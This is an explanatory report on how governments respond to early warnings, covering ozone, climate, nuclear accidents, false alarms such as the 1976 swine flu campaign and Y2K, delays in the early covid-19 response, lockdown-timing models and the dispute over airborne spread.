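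Scientific advisers warned President Johnson in 1965 that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels could alter the climate. In 1979, a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. The foreword to its report warned that a wait-and-see policy might mean waiting until it was too late.

Agreeing on a range did not mean that scientists agreed on how urgent the problem was. McKitrick (2020), an economist critical of mainstream climate science, points out that a 1983 US National Academy report said the lower half of the range was more likely. But Science Feedback, a fact-checking group, finds that predictions of the overall pace of warming have been fairly consistent and accurate since at least 1990. In 1995, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, reported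 a discernible human influence on the climate.

| Danger | Clear early warning | Expert agreement | Binding treaty adopted | Years from warning to treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss | 1974 | About 1986 that the risk was serious, 1988 that CFCs had done damage | 1987 | 13 |
| Smoking | 1950 | 1964 | 2003 | 53 |
| Climate change | 1965 | 1979 on the likely scale of warming, 1995 that people were affecting the climate | 1997, with limits for rich countries only | 32 |

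These dates involve some judgement. Countries could restrict smoking without a treaty, so the 53 years exaggerate the delay for smoking. The table understates the delay for climate change. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding limits, but the United States never ratified it. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country chooses its own target and is not legally bound to meet it. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 50% higher than in 1990.

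Governments acted to protect the ozone layer after experts agreed that there was a serious risk but before there was proof of damage. On climate change, experts agreed both that the risk was serious and that damage was proven before governments adopted even a partial treaty. Greater certainty therefore can't explain why the response to ozone depletion was more successful. Cost is a more likely explanation, because a small number of companies made CFCs, whereas fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy.

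### When problem, solution and politics coincide

The political scientist John Kingdon offered a general explanation of why governments suddenly act on problems they have long known about in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He interviewed people working on health and transport policy in Washington, and described three processes that run largely independently.

Kingdon described three processes that shape policy. In one, events or statistics draw attention to a problem. In another, specialists work out proposals, often years before anyone wants them. In the third, elections, public opinion and interest groups change what politicians are willing to do. When the three coincide, a "policy window" opens, usually briefly. Someone, whom Kingdon called a policy entrepreneur, also has to connect a proposal to the problem while people are paying attention.

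The Montreal Protocol fits this account. The ozone hole drew attention to the problem, the Vienna Convention had created a forum for negotiations, and American industry had accepted controls. Benedick and Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN's environment programme, brought these three elements together. Climate change also received plenty of attention and many proposals, but expensive measures were rarely politically feasible.

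Kingdon's account is less useful for prediction, because a historian who already knows the outcome can find a problem, a solution and favourable politics behind any success, or one of them missing from any failure. But it gives people who expect a crisis a reason to prepare a proposal in advance, since the window for action may close before they can write one.

### Why only one nuclear accident quickly produced treaties

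Three nuclear accidents show how differently governments can respond to a warning shot, a limited harm or demonstration that reveals a larger danger. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released very little radiation, but about 140,000 people left the area. American regulators tightened requirements for training and emergency planning, and the industry set up its own inspection body. Other countries studied the accident and improved their plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began offering safety reviews to countries that asked for them, but governments signed no treaty.

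The explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 spread radioactive material across Europe. The Soviet Union said nothing until workers at a Swedish plant detected the fallout two days later. Within five months of the explosion, governments had adopted two treaties through the IAEA, one requiring countries to report such accidents promptly and the other on emergency assistance. The drafters could build on voluntary guidelines that the agency had published on both subjects in 1984 and 1985.

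The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan. Switzerland later proposed a binding amendment on reactor safety that could have required expensive changes to old plants. Other countries, including the United States, opposed it, and in 2015 governments settled for a declaration.

Comparing these accidents with the ozone case suggests five conditions that make an international agreement more likely.

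| Condition | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Fukushima | Ozone hole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trusted institution already exists | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The cause is clear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not until 1988 |
| Serious harm crosses borders | No | Yes | Little | Expected |
| Governments' interests align | Not tested | Yes | No | Mostly |
| A solution is ready | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
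| Result | Voluntary reviews | Two treaties | Non-binding plan | Binding cuts |

The ozone case shows that a clear cause isn't essential, and Fukushima shows that an institution and a clear cause aren't enough. The table supports few other conclusions, because five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways and it covers only four cases. The conditions also come from the cases they are supposed to explain, so they need testing on others.

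Climate change is one such test. It has long had an institution devoted to it, a well-established cause and harm that crosses borders, and it now has many workable solutions. The most obvious thing missing is a strong enough incentive for governments to act.

How much an agreement demands of governments may matter as much as any of these conditions. Within months of the Chernobyl accident, governments agreed to treaties on sharing information and helping one another, which demanded little of them. They did not agree on a binding treaty on the safety of nuclear plants until 1994, and even that left most of the details to each country. A treaty reached soon after an accident can therefore do little to prevent another.

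### How many alarms were false

Most of these histories are about warnings that turned out to be right. For its 2001 report, the European Environment Agency invited industry to submit cases in which precaution had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable examples. The agency tried to fill this gap in its 2013 report, *Late lessons from early warnings*, with *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter by the environmental policy specialists Hansen and Tickner.

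Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts from industry, universities, think tanks and campaign groups, and found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk did not exist. They relied first on reviews by international bodies, then on national reviews, and on individual studies only where there were no reviews.

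| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| The risk was real | 28 |
| Regulators never acted on the alarm | 11 |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk created or threatened to create another | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is "misplaced", but their own figures leave more room for doubt. If all 32 disputed risks turned out to be harmless, there could be as many as 36 false alarms, more than the number of real risks. The 88 cases were accusations of overreaction, mostly from a few books by critics of regulation, so the figure of four out of 88 shows only how many of those accusations Hansen and Tickner accepted, not how often warnings turn out to be false.

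The 11 alarms that led to no regulation also deserve more attention, because a false alarm can do harm even if regulators don't act on it. One was the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism. Hansen and Tickner did not count it because no government restricted the vaccine. But large studies found no link, and vaccination rates in Britain fell because parents believed the claim.

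The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt to count false alarms but made the more basic objection that the review labelled highly uncertain risks as "real". For instance, he argued that it treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as measured facts, and disputed statistical links as proven causes. Such criteria could hide actual false alarms. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, and published the full list so that others could check it.

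The four cases they did accept were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, American limits on irradiating food, a 1971 decision to plant extra corn against a crop disease, and the swine flu vaccination campaign of 1976. The vaccination campaign is the most instructive because officials had good reasons for it. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new flu strain, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, and new strains had always led to major epidemics. President Ford consulted experts, who voted unanimously for mass vaccination, and he requested $135 million to vaccinate the whole country.

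The rule from the start of this report suggests that the gamble was not foolish. The 1968 flu epidemic had cost the United States about $3.9 billion. If the vaccine could prevent half of a similar loss, spending $135 million on it made sense as long as the chance of an epidemic was above about 7%.

The epidemic never came. Officials suspended the campaign after about 40 million people had received the vaccine and 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, had been reported, including six deaths. The disorder was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among others. The government later paid $83 million in compensation.

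A member of the government's advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. The head of the disease control agency thought that distribution would then take too long, a reasonable worry since flu had spread faster than the vaccine in 1957. But according to the minutes, the full committee never properly considered the idea. The campaign continued despite a British experiment in which only four of six volunteers developed symptoms, all of them minor. Several scientists felt that Ford had already made up his mind when he consulted them, so the unanimous vote may have concealed doubts.

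### Whether the year-2000 effort was needed

In the late 1990s, companies and governments spent an estimated $300 billion to $500 billion fixing computers that stored years as two digits. Such a computer might read "00" as 1900, and many people feared that power stations, banks and aircraft would fail at midnight on 31 December 1999. Very little went wrong, and observers still disagree about why.

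The economist John Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, argues that most of the money spent preparing for Y2K was wasted. He compares places that prepared with places that did little, such as Italy, whose official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and many small businesses and schools. Those that did little had few problems. Consultants had also predicted that 35% of failures would happen in 1999, as systems began handling dates in 2000. Quiggin knew of no critical failure that year, and took this as a sign that there would be few or none in 2000. He thinks people should have waited and fixed whatever broke, except in a few essential systems.

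Quiggin blames one-sided incentives. A manager who argued for waiting would gain little if nothing happened and take the blame if something did, while one who paid for a full overhaul could treat an uneventful New Year as proof that it had worked.

In *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017), Martyn Thomas, who led Y2K work at a large consulting firm, gives evidence that the danger was real. When Chrysler set the clocks at one of its factories forward to 31 December 1999, the security system shut down and nobody could get in or out. In December 1999, a date fault in credit card machines delayed thousands of British shops and their customers. Thomas also describes tests of 832 industrial controllers by the food company Kraft. About a tenth of them used dates, and 4% of those, or roughly three controllers, had faults. Kraft had to check all 832 to find them, and any one of the faults could have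 stopped a production line.

Both sides also have an explanation for Italy. The Conversation points out that software companies sent corrections to customers worldwide, so people who did nothing still benefited from others' work. Quiggin replies that this fits badly with the claim that somebody had to check huge numbers of devices one by one. He adds that if free corrections were enough for Italy, Australia could have relied on them too. But this would not have worked if every country had relied on them.

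The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem concluded in *Y2K Aftermath* that the American effort was justified, but acknowledged that far fewer embedded chips had failed than expected. Quiggin says that neither the US nor the Australian government properly compared the costs with the benefits afterwards. The most plausible reading is that the fault was real and some repairs were essential, but that many organisations spent too much on systems they could have fixed later.

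### Judging warnings by their outcomes

Studying only famous disasters can give a badly misleading picture of how officials respond to warnings. Suppose officials receive 1,000 warnings, of which 50 are true. They act on 40 of the true ones and correctly dismiss 900 of the 950 false ones, so they are right 94% of the time. A historian who studies only the ten disasters that result will find that officials ignored a warning before each one, and may conclude that they always ignore warnings.

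Historians also know how each case ended. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of unfamiliar historical events and told some of them the outcome. Those who were told rated that outcome as more likely than the others did, and believed they would have seen it coming. Molina and Rowland's paper likewise now looks like an obvious warning, and the alarm over swine flu like an obvious mistake. But in 1976, the evidence for a flu epidemic may well have seemed the stronger of the two, since soldiers had already fallen ill and nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone.

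A fairer test would take every warning of a given kind from a given period, including forgotten ones, and judge each response by what people knew at the time. Neither the agency's reports nor the review of 88 alleged false alarms did this. The first months of covid-19 come closer to this test in one respect, because governments around the world faced the same danger within a few weeks, and researchers can compare how quickly each acted.

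## The early pandemic, from first warning to action

On 30 December 2019, the health authority in Wuhan, a Chinese city of about 11 million people, sent hospitals urgent notices about an unexplained pneumonia. Within three months, governments had told more than two billion people to stay at home. Much of the important evidence was available within the first month, but most governments did little until the third.

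### January

The notices leaked online, and on 31 December the authority announced 27 cases. It said it had found no clear evidence that the disease spread between people. Staff at the World Health Organization (WHO) noticed the announcement and asked China for details. Taiwan began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December. Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, had already warned colleagues in a private chat, and on 3 January the police reprimanded him for it.

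Some foreign specialists were also paying attention. Jeremy Farrar, then head of the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, emailed two senior colleagues when he returned to work on 3 January, according to his account published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). He saw earlier outbreaks, including SARS, as warnings of what was coming. SARS, a related disease, had killed 774 people in 2002 and 2003 and cost an estimated $40 billion.

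The evidence improved quickly. On 11 January, scientists put the virus's genetic sequence online, so laboratories anywhere could design a test. Thailand found a case two days later. On 20 January, the Chinese doctor Zhong Nanshan said on state television that the virus was spreading between people, and on 23 January the authorities closed off Wuhan. The next day, doctors reported in *The Lancet* that six of 41 early hospital patients had died.

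WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January but could not agree on whether the outbreak was a "public health emergency of international concern", WHO's highest formal alarm. WHO declared one on 30 January, when it knew of about 7,800 cases, only 98 of them outside China, and no deaths outside China. It advised countries not to restrict travel or trade.

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO set up at its members' request, concluded in May 2021 that WHO could have declared the emergency by 22 January 2020, eight days before it did. The Panel partly blamed international health rules that made rapid action harder. But an earlier declaration might have changed little, because most governments chose to wait and see even after the real one. The declaration was public, official and heard by every government at once, so it was about as close to a fire alarm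 as a new disease is likely to get. The governments' response supports Katja Grace's point that people often ignore alarms.

### February

The Panel called February 2020 a lost month for the world. Heather Hallett, the former judge who chairs the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic, used the same phrase about the United Kingdom in *Module 2 Report* in November 2025. She summed up the response of the country's four governments as "too little, too late".

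All four UK governments knew that in a "reasonable worst case" the virus would infect up to 80% of the population. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Extract of briefing from The Executive Office*, a Northern Ireland briefing dated 17 February, covers this scenario. In the UK as a whole, 80% was about 54 million people. If 1% of them died, there would be roughly 540,000 deaths.

Ministers could know the worst-case figure of 540,000 deaths and still think it unlikely. But even a 10% chance of that many deaths is an expected loss of 54,000 lives. Under the rule forecasters use to decide when to prepare for a storm, that was ample reason to buy tests and masks and draft plans for closures, none of which required anyone to stay at home.

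The people at the top of government were slow to get involved. The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report* notes that the Cabinet did not meet during the February half-term holiday. Officials and other ministers did meet, and COBR, the government's emergency committee, had discussed the virus as early as January. But the prime minister, Boris Johnson, did not chair a COBR meeting about the virus until March.

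Ministers also believed that the country was ready. The health department gave what Hallett calls misleading assurances, and many people outside it shared the belief. According to the Institute for Government's *Five things we learned from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry report*, the inquiry criticised the department's top civil servant for failing to correct the "overenthusiastic impression" that the health secretary, Matt Hancock, had given the prime minister's office. The existing plan was for influenza, and officials took too long to see that it would be inadequate. None of the four governments had planned for a lockdown or how to end one.

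On 20 February, doctors in northern Italy identified a patient with no obvious link to China, and within days the government had sealed off 11 towns. Most other European governments still waited to act, even though they could now see the disease overwhelming hospitals in a rich country with a modern health system.

### March

Italy imposed a national lockdown on 9 March. On 11 March, WHO's head described the outbreak as a pandemic, a word with no legal force under the international rules. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues, 2022) lists Ireland, Albania, Poland, Spain, Serbia, Austria, the Czech Republic and Lithuania as having also locked down by 16 March. These governments may have copied Italy or responded separately to similar numbers. Either way, lockdowns had looked like something only China would do, and they became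 normal within a week.

England recorded its first death on 5 March. A week later, the government asked people with a cough or fever to isolate themselves, aiming to slow the virus rather than stop it. By 13 March, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, it was clear that there were several times as many cases as officials had thought, and that hospitals might not cope.

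That weekend, Johnson's advisers worked out a new strategy in the prime minister's office. The BBC's *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story* describes photographs of whiteboards covered in hand-drawn charts and bullet points. On 16 March the government advised people to avoid social contact, and on 23 March it ordered them to stay at home, 53 days after WHO declared an emergency.

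Hallett doesn't think lockdowns are a good way to deal with a pandemic. She concludes that the governments had to lock down by 23 March, but only because they had failed to act earlier. She thinks the lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary if they had introduced the advice of 16 March sooner.

### Places that moved early

Taiwan opened an epidemic command centre on 20 January, the day before it confirmed its first case. It soon banned mask exports, and by the end of the month it had linked health insurance and travel records so that doctors could see which patients had been to affected areas. In 2020, Taiwan recorded seven deaths and had no national lockdown.

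South Korea and the United States both identified their first case on 20 January. A week later, when South Korea had only four confirmed cases, its officials called medical companies to a meeting at a Seoul railway station and promised to approve a test quickly. They approved the first on 4 February. In the United States, many of the government's test kits were faulty, and regulators did not let a wide range of laboratories use their own tests until 29 February. By then South Korea was testing thousands of people a day in response to a large outbreak in the city of Daegu. It brought that outbreak under control in March without a national lockdown.

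The usual explanation is that both places had recently faced a related disease. Taiwan had suffered badly from SARS, and South Korea had an outbreak of MERS in 2015. The table compares them with three other places, using rounded official figures.

| Place | Earlier outbreak | Recorded covid-19 deaths per million by the end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | SARS, dozens of deaths | 0.3 |
| South Korea | MERS, 38 deaths | 18 |
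| Canada | SARS, 44 deaths | About 400 |
| New Zealand | One case of SARS | 5 |
| United Kingdom | Four cases of SARS | About 1,100 |

Canada is the clearest problem for this explanation. Toronto had the worst SARS outbreak outside Asia, and an official commission afterwards urged governments not to wait for scientific certainty before protecting people. Yet Ontario let most of its post-SARS mask stockpile expire, and Canadian politicians paid little attention to covid-19 until early March. New Zealand had almost no experience of SARS. It locked down on 25 March, two days after Britain, but at that point it had only about 200 cases and no deaths.

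Experience with earlier outbreaks seems to have helped where it led to institutions or laws that officials could use. Taiwan set up its command centre after SARS, and South Korea changed its laws after MERS so that regulators could approve tests in an emergency. Britain held an exercise in 2016 based on an imaginary MERS outbreak, but its main plan was still for flu. Geography also matters, since Taiwan and New Zealand are islands and South Korea's only land border is closed. Five places are too few to separate these influences.

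SARS was also a slightly misleading guide to covid-19. People without symptoms rarely spread SARS, so isolating the sick was enough to end the outbreak, but people with covid-19 could infect others before they felt ill. Memories of SARS led Taiwan to act early against a disease that turned out to be harder to contain.

### What a week of delay costs

Arnold and colleagues estimate that confirmed cases in England grew about 1.21-fold each day before social distancing slowed them, which means that they doubled roughly every three and a half days. At that rate, growth over *d* days is 2^(*d*/3.5):

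- One week: 2² = 4 times as many cases.
- Two weeks: 2⁴ = 16 times as many.
- Three weeks: 2⁶ = 64 times as many.

Deaths come too late to be a useful signal. Suppose that one infected person in 100 dies, exactly three weeks after infection. When the first person dies, about 100 people will have been infected around the same day as that person, three weeks earlier. If infections have doubled every three and a half days since then, about 6,400 people are now catching the virus each day. A government that waits for the first death before acting will therefore see about 64 deaths a day three weeks later, even if its measures stop every new infection immediately.

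But a week's delay doesn't necessarily mean four times as many deaths. People may become more careful without an order, and a measure that stops the virus spreading in the street may not stop it in care homes. To account for these effects, researchers build a model of the epidemic, adjust it until it reproduces what happened, and then run it again with the measures starting on different dates.

Using a fairly simple model, Arnold and colleagues estimated that growth in cases slowed to 6% a day under social distancing, and that cases fell by 4% a day under lockdown. They then moved both changes a week earlier and estimated deaths by multiplying the resulting number of cases by the share of confirmed cases that had ended in death. In the model, the earlier start led to 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June and cut the time needed in full lockdown from 69 days to 35.

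The inquiry relied on a more detailed model by Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. They divided people by age and by whether they had caught the virus, were infectious or had recovered, and modelled hospitals and care homes separately. They fitted the model to deaths, hospital admissions, test results and blood samples from each region of England. They estimated that introducing measures a week earlier would have reduced deaths by 1 July from 48,600 to 25,600, which is the source of the inquiry's figure of 23,000. With measures a week later, the estimate was 132,800 deaths.

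Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020), in *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States*, modelled linked US counties using reported infections, deaths and data on people's movements. They estimated that acting a week earlier would have prevented 54% of reported deaths by 3 May, and acting two weeks earlier 89%. Their first draft estimated that acting a week earlier would have prevented 62% of infections, according to the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness' *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States* (2020), but the later version lowered this to 57%. The Johns Hopkins Novel Coronavirus Research Compendium's *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States* warned that Pei and colleagues had grouped all the measures together and that the results applied mainly to densely populated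 areas.

| Estimate | Change | Deaths as modelled or observed | Deaths with earlier action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knock and colleagues, England | One week earlier | 48,600 | 25,600 |
| Arnold and colleagues, England | One week earlier | 46,400 | 12,000 |
| Pei and colleagues, United States | One week earlier | 100% | 46% |

These results agree that a week mattered, but not on how much. The two estimates of lives saved in England differ by about 11,000, although they cover nearly the same period. Knock and colleagues' own margin of error is even wider. They estimate that 15,900 to 38,400 people would have died with earlier action, so it could have prevented anywhere from about 10,000 to 33,000 deaths.

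### The case against the estimates

The inquiry's executive summary said that modelling "has established" the reduction in deaths. In February 2026 the UK's statistics watchdog, the Office for Statistics Regulation, objected in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* that this was too certain. It also found that the summary had misdescribed the scenario by attributing the 23,000 fewer deaths to an earlier lockdown alone. Neil Ferguson, one of the modellers, confirmed that they had also moved the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier.

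In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah, the inquiry's secretary, accepted that "established" was "too definitive" but stood by the finding on timing, which he said rested on all the evidence the inquiry had heard. He also pointed out that the published paper had not made the role of the voluntary measures clear.

The academics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson are more critical. Johnston (2026) reports in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* that they argue the inquiry turned a "what if" scenario into a historical fact, and that the model can't separate the effect of legal restrictions from that of voluntary changes in behaviour. These objections are reasonable, but their complaint that the modelling never appeared in a scientific journal is wrong, because *Science Translational Medicine* published Knock and colleagues' paper in 2021.

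The most serious technical challenge comes from *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (Wood, Wit and colleagues, 2024), which estimates when people caught the virus by working backwards from dates of death, using the typical time between infection and death. The estimates suggest that new infections in England peaked before the lockdown of 23 March. A separate survey, which asked a random sample of people with antibodies when their symptoms had begun, suggested a slightly earlier peak. *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* (2020) had used the same method based on deaths during the first wave and reached the same conclusion.

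Wood and colleagues argue that Knock and colleagues found otherwise because the Knock model allowed the transmission rate to change direction only at selected dates, mostly those of government decisions. Wood and Wit rebuilt the model with a more flexible rate and changed several other settings. In the rebuilt model, infections began to fall before the lockdown.

If Wood and colleagues are right, the stay-at-home order may not have been necessary to reverse the first wave. In that case, the advice of 16 March and people's own caution probably reversed it, and both could have come sooner. The finding therefore weakens the case for a lockdown much more than the case for acting early. *Comparing the impact on COVID‐19 mortality of self‐imposed behavior change*, a study of 13 countries, also considers early action with and without a lockdown. Spain recorded 23,467 deaths in the first 50 days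 of its epidemic. The study estimates that it would have had 3,487 if it had closed down two weeks earlier, and 11,430 if people had changed their behaviour equally early without any government order.

The timing of a stay-at-home order may also matter less in some places than in others. *Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* found that timing changed the time to peak daily cases and deaths by only about a day on average, though the effect was larger in the regions that acted last. However, the time to a peak is a poor guide to its height, since two outbreaks can peak on the same day even if one has a quarter as many deaths as the other.

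Another objection is that restrictions do harm. Wood and colleagues estimate that Britain's measures saved at most 3 million years of life and cost at least £1 trillion, or about £330,000 per year of life. The health service usually pays no more than £30,000 for the same gain. They also argue that the economic damage may eventually shorten lives, as they believe the 2008 financial crisis did.

This calculation attributes all the economic damage to the restrictions, although Wood and colleagues accept that some of it would have happened anyway. It also compares what Britain did with doing very little, rather than with acting sooner. If acting a week earlier had halved the time in lockdown, as Arnold and colleagues estimate, it would have reduced the economic damage as well as deaths.

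But the estimates stop in the early summer of 2020. Knock and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier lockdown could have left more people without immunity and so led to a larger second wave, unless the government had also brought forward its autumn measures. Some of the 23,000 might then have died a few months later.

### Why governments waited

Missing information explains much of the delay in January, when the Chinese authorities were slow to confirm that the virus spread between people, but less of the delay in February. By early that month, doctors in Wuhan had reported that 41% of the patients in one study had probably caught the virus in hospital. Wood and colleagues note that the British models still left out hospital infections, which made up as much as 60% of serious cases in Scotland at the peak.

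Some information was also missing because of earlier inaction. British officials did not know until mid-March how far the virus had spread because they had so few tests. South Korea also had few tests in January, but it fixed the shortage before its large outbreak began.

Disbelief is harder to measure, because ministers rarely record that they don't believe a briefing. British ministers had the 80% figure but did not act as if it might come true. The assurances that the country was well prepared made this easier, because ministers could accept that the virus was dangerous and still assume that somebody had it under control.

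The lack of prepared options made every other problem worse. Without enough tests, tracers or plans for limited closures, the government had few options between mild advice and shutting down the country. Because the stronger measures were so drastic, officials had good reason to want more evidence before using them. South Korea, by contrast, started with a meeting with some companies, and almost nothing would have been lost if the virus had died out.

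Leaders were also afraid of overreacting. In a speech on 3 February, Johnson warned that new diseases might set off a panic and cause economic damage beyond what was "medically rational". WHO had reason to be cautious too. In 2009 it had declared a swine flu pandemic that proved fairly mild, and European parliamentarians accused it of exaggerating. Britain's scientific advisers, who did not all agree, had advised against an early lockdown.

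The autumn of 2020 helps to separate these causes. By then, officials had much better data, more tests and the experience of one lockdown, and scientists had been predicting a second wave for months. The UK government still did not impose a short "circuit breaker" lockdown in England in late September or early October. Hallett thinks one might have made the November lockdown shorter or unnecessary. Missing information and a lack of options can't explain much of that delay. The remaining explanations are that ministers did not believe the forecasts, or that they did but were unwilling to accept the immediate harm a lockdown would do.

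Scotland introduced strict local measures quickly that autumn and avoided a nationwide lockdown until the more infectious Alpha variant arrived in the winter. Its government had much the same evidence as the UK government.

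## Disagreement and premature agreement among pandemic experts

Governments in 2020 relied on scientists who were still learning about the virus. Specialists argued for so long about how it spreads that the WHO took almost two years to describe it as airborne. The UK's advisers reached a unanimous view within weeks on whether to suppress the first wave completely, and the government changed course three days later.

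### How long it took to call the virus airborne

In a brief dated 27 March 2020, WHO advised that the COVID-19 virus spread by contact and by droplets, which reach people within about a metre of someone who is coughing or sneezing. The brief's summary appears in *Modes of transmission of virus causing COVID-19* (2020), from PAHO, WHO's office for the Americas. On 28 March, WHO posted on social media: "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne."

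If WHO was right, people could protect themselves by keeping their distance and washing their hands. But if the virus also floated in the air, they would need ventilation and better masks as well, even when they were across the room from an infected person.

Documents published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry show that NERVTAG, a British advisory committee on new respiratory viruses, had already recognised on 13 January that the virus might be airborne. The Environmental Modelling Group (EMG) raised the possibility again in April. EMG was a subgroup of the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), the government's main source of scientific advice in the pandemic.

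Lidia Morawska, an Australian physicist who studies airborne particles, led a group that tried in April 2020 to persuade WHO that COVID-19 spreads through the air, with little success. In July she and Donald Milton, an American expert on how respiratory viruses spread, published an appeal to health authorities, supported by 239 scientists. They asked for better ventilation, air filters and less crowding indoors. WHO updated its guidance three days later, but its position changed only gradually.

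| Date | WHO's position |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | The virus is not airborne |
| July 2020 | Airborne spread is possible in crowded, badly ventilated rooms, but unproven |
| December 2020 | It can occur in such rooms when people spend a long time together |
| April 2021 | People can catch the virus by inhaling it, both close up and further away |
| December 2021 | WHO uses the word "airborne" for ordinary spread |

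In April 2024, WHO and four other public health agencies agreed on a common vocabulary. They stopped dividing the particles an infected person breathes or coughs out into droplets and aerosols, and now call them all "infectious respiratory particles", whatever their size. A disease spreads "through the air" if people inhale these particles or get them on their eyes, nose or mouth. The agreement did not settle which precautions hospitals should take against which disease.

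### Why specialists disagreed about droplets

Part of the dispute was about the size that separates droplets from aerosols. WHO counted anything wider than 5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) as a droplet. One guidance document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry gives this definition but also states that a droplet of 5 to 10 micrometres can stay airborne beyond two metres.

A short calculation shows why 5 micrometres is a poor dividing line. A small particle in still air soon falls at a steady speed of

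*v* = *ρgd*² / 18*μ*,

where *ρ* is the particle's density, *g* is gravity, *d* is its diameter and *μ* is the viscosity of air. Because the diameter is squared, a particle twice as wide falls four times as fast. For water droplets released 1.5 metres above the floor, the formula gives these times:

| Diameter in micrometres | Time to reach the floor |
|---|---|
| 5 | 33 minutes |
| 10 | 8 minutes |
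| 50 | 20 seconds |
| 100 | 5 seconds |

Real particles also shrink as they dry, and air currents can keep them up for longer. A cutoff near 100 micrometres therefore separates particles that fall from those that float much better than a cutoff of 5 micrometres does. Aerosol engineer Linsey Marr and her colleagues later traced the lower figure to research on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis bacteria have to get deep into the lungs, and only particles smaller than about 5 micrometres reliably do so. Later writers seem to have confused the size that reaches the deep lung with the size that stays in the air.

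The two sides also read the same evidence differently. Most people who caught covid-19 had been close to someone infected, and many infection-control specialists took this as a sign that droplets spread the virus. Aerosol scientists replied that fine particles are also most concentrated near the person who breathes them out, as cigarette smoke is near a smoker.

Suppose 95% of infections would happen at close range if droplets were the main route, and 85% if aerosols were. Each close-range infection then multiplies the odds for droplets by only about 1.1 (95 ÷ 85), while each infection at a distance triples the odds for aerosols (15 ÷ 5). A few well-studied outbreaks could therefore provide more evidence than many routine cases. But contact tracers mostly looked for people who had been close to a patient, so they were likely to miss the more informative infections at a distance.

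One such outbreak followed a choir rehearsal in Washington state in March 2020. Of the 60 people who sang for two and a half hours with one infected member, 52 definitely or probably caught the virus. Coughs landing on people nearby do not easily explain so many infections. But the singers had also sat close together, shared snacks and stacked chairs, so a determined sceptic could blame droplets or surfaces.

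Infection-control specialists wanted trials showing that different precautions would prevent infections in hospitals, which was a reasonable request before giving scarce respirators to every nurse. But CATA (2025), an alliance that campaigned for better protection of health workers, complains that the officials who wrote British hospital guidance sought randomised trials while producing no evidence for their own belief that the virus spread by droplets. In a statement published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a witness defends starting from what was known about similar viruses, such as SARS, and from years of research. Previous research is a sensible starting point, but it doesn't justify demanding much stronger evidence for airborne spread than for droplet spread.

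Barry Jones of CATA told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) that EMG had advised SAGE in April 2020 that the virus probably spread by aerosols and that the dividing line between aerosols and droplets was 100 micrometres. He said this advice was ignored. EMG's own papers are less clear-cut. Two weeks later, the group wrote in *Environmental influence on transmission* (2020) that surfaces were probably the most important route. Another SAGE paper, the UK government's *Transmission of SARS CoV 2 and Mitigating Measures*, used the 5-micrometre line. Many of the scientists closest to the question seem to have been undecided still.

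EMG also suggested improving poor ventilation as a precaution. This was good advice even though EMG was probably wrong about the main route of spread, because opening a window is so easy that even a small chance of airborne spread justifies it.

In March 2026, the Inquiry concluded that Britain's early hospital guidance had been flawed because its writers did not properly consider airborne spread. Hallett (2026) recommends that future guidance cover every plausible route until there is enough evidence to rule one out, and that experts on how viruses travel help to write it. This approach would have led to earlier advice on ventilation. It would also have supported scrubbing surfaces, which turned out to matter little. In 2021, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated that the chance of catching the virus from one contact with a contaminated surface was less than 1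 in 10,000. People writing such guidance therefore still have to judge whether each precaution would do enough good to justify the effort and expense.

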